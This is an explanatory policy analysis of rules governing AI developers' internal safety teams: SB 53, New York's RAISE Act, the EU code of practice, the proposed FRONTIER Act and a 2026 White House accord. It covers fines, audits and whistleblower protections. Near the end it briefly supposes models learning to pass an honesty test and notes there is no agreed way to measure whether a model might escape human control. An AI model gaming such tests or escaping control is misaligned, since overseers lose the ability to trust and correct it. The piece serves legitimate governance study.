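Since 2025, three sets of rules have begun to regulate how AI developers organise their safety work. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover companies that train the largest models, and place the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance with it by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter applies to the most powerful models.

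| | SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Duties apply since August 2025, and fines are possible since August 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Internal responsibility | The company publishes its governance practices and has to follow them | The company assigns oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance to particular people or bodies | Similar to SB 53 |
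| Resources | No requirement | Staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to the risk | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on catastrophic risk | A promise not to retaliate, and yearly reminders to staff of the company's policy | No section of its own, but the state's general labour law applies |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

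SB 53 mostly makes companies keep their own promises. A large developer has to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a company's framework gives the head of safety the power to delay a launch by two weeks, the chief executive would break the law by ignoring that power, but the company could still remove it from the framework and publish an explanation.

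The law also protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors at least once a quarter. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

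The EU code is the most specific about independence. A company can satisfy it by making an executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for monitoring risk, provided that this person doesn't also run research or product development. A chief science officer who doubled as head of safety wouldn't qualify. The code is also the only one of the three to mention computing power, but it lets companies decide what amount is "appropriate", so it wouldn't have settled the argument over OpenAI's 20%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

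These rules would do little for the team with the ranking change, because they deal mainly with catastrophes such as biological attacks, not inflammatory posts or scam ads. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer for large platforms. Since 2023, it has required them to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources. A platform can't remove the head of that function without the board's approval. Meta was subject to this requirement the whole time its ad-safety team worked under the 0.15% limit, which suggests that an independent compliance officer doesn't by itself give other safety staff power over revenue.

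### Has anyone enforced these rules?

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined an AI developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had rated High for cyber risk, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

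That dispute shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to their own words. A company can be caught breaking a promise that "safety staff may delay any launch by two weeks", but it can hardly be caught breaking a promise to "take safety staff's views into account". Lawyers who notice this will advise their clients to write frameworks with the vaguer kind of promise.

Lawsuits may influence companies sooner than fines do. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer crime law. The state also sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleging that the company had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents in either case, the safety team's written warnings could become evidence. Executives who expect this may take such warnings more seriously,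 or ask staff to put fewer of them in writing.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require large developers to publish a framework and, every year, hire an independent auditor. The auditor would examine the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. If the head of safety objected to five launches in a year and the chief executive overruled her each time without giving a reason, the auditor could hardly describe her as empowered. The company would have to publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the report.

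This yearly audit would check whether a company follows its own framework. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises the same feature in an OpenAI proposal because a company with a weak framework can pass such an audit. The bill partly addresses this by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a government-licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's governance are good enough, and report at least every six months.

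After receiving a report, the company would have 14 days to explain how it will carry out the recommended changes. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that plan is enough, and the government would receive the result within 30 days of the original report. But the bill doesn't list failure to make the changes among the violations that carry a fine, so a company could apparently launch even if the verifier considers its plan inadequate.

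The government could stop a model only if the danger was imminent. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. The Secretary would have to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the suspension order.

For less urgent dangers, the bill's standard of acceptable risk is loose, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the model in the earlier example, with $600 million of expected damage, had expected benefits of $10 billion, it would pass even if a delay costing $50 million could halve the risk. A safety team could not cite the standard to argue for that delay.

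The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to publish information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That could displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, and it isn't clear whether California's would survive in full. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system is ready, there may be a period when neither works. Verifiers would need licences before they could start, and the government would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules.

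*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. But President Trump opposes federal legislation, Duball reports, and Congress hasn't passed the bill.

### The White House accord

The main federal arrangement is voluntary for now. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The companies also agreed to give the staff who oversee these controls enough power to do their jobs.

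Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. In October, the task force that supervises the accord told AI companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord itself had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on five. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

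| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee review whether it has kept to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

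In September, the companies agreed to empower their oversight staff, which is the part of the accord that matters most to a safety team. The deadlines they set in December include one for having a team but none for giving it any power. A company could meet the first deadline by moving five engineers into a new group that only writes reports.

The other commitments are loose too. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold the committee meeting, so a company that misses the date hasn't clearly broken its word. The internal controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined these areas (IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026)). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines also don't specify whether the companies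 will publish the results or what happens if an auditor finds a serious fault.

Even so, the accord may help some teams. A head of safety at Nvidia or SpaceX who has never met the board can now point to a promise that her company's chief executive signed in front of the president. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law "over time", so companies have a reason to build an arrangement that could pass an inspection later.

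### Leverage or paperwork?

People disagree about whether outside rules like these strengthen safety teams or only add paperwork. The best evidence that they help comes from other industries. Fair-lending teams got much of their influence from government examiners, and Meta verified every advertiser in Taiwan once the fines for unverified scam ads could exceed its profit there. In both cases, the rule changed what executives expected to lose, so the safety team no longer had to persuade them on its own.

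By that measure, most of the AI rules are weak. Suppose a company ignores its own framework because a month's delay would cost it $300 million. Under SB 53, the fine for a single violation is at most $1 million. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation, so 30 days could cost $30 million, a tenth of what the company saves. Defying one of the bill's emergency orders could cost $10 million a day, or $300 million over the same 30 days. If the company had annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to these sums, but the fines alone would give an executive good reason to obey the EU and little reason to obey California.

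The sceptics' best evidence is that forcing banks to appoint risk officers, as US law did, made no clear difference to how safe the banks were. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise". She thinks companies also need a duty to fix the faults that testers find, common measurement standards and a clear division of responsibilities. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risk.

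Rules can also lock in bad methods. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might escape human control, and that binding rules are slow to change because agencies have to consult the public and justify each revision. If a regulator had required a particular honesty test in 2025, companies might still be running it in 2028, long after their models had learned to pass it. The lender avoided a small version of this problem because regulators had no list of approved methods, so it felt free to try a better way of reducing bias.

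This objection is strong against rules about how to test a model, but much weaker against rules about who decides. Even without a reliable test for deception, an outsider can check whether the head of safety reports to the board, whether executives put overrides in writing, or whether the company fired someone for raising an alarm. A company can obey such rules half-heartedly, so the outsider also has to look at what happened when the safety team said no. A yearly count of objections and overrides would be an easy way to start. Neither SB 53 nor the White House deadlines require one, but the government could make it part of the minimum requirements for frameworks under the FRONTIER Act.
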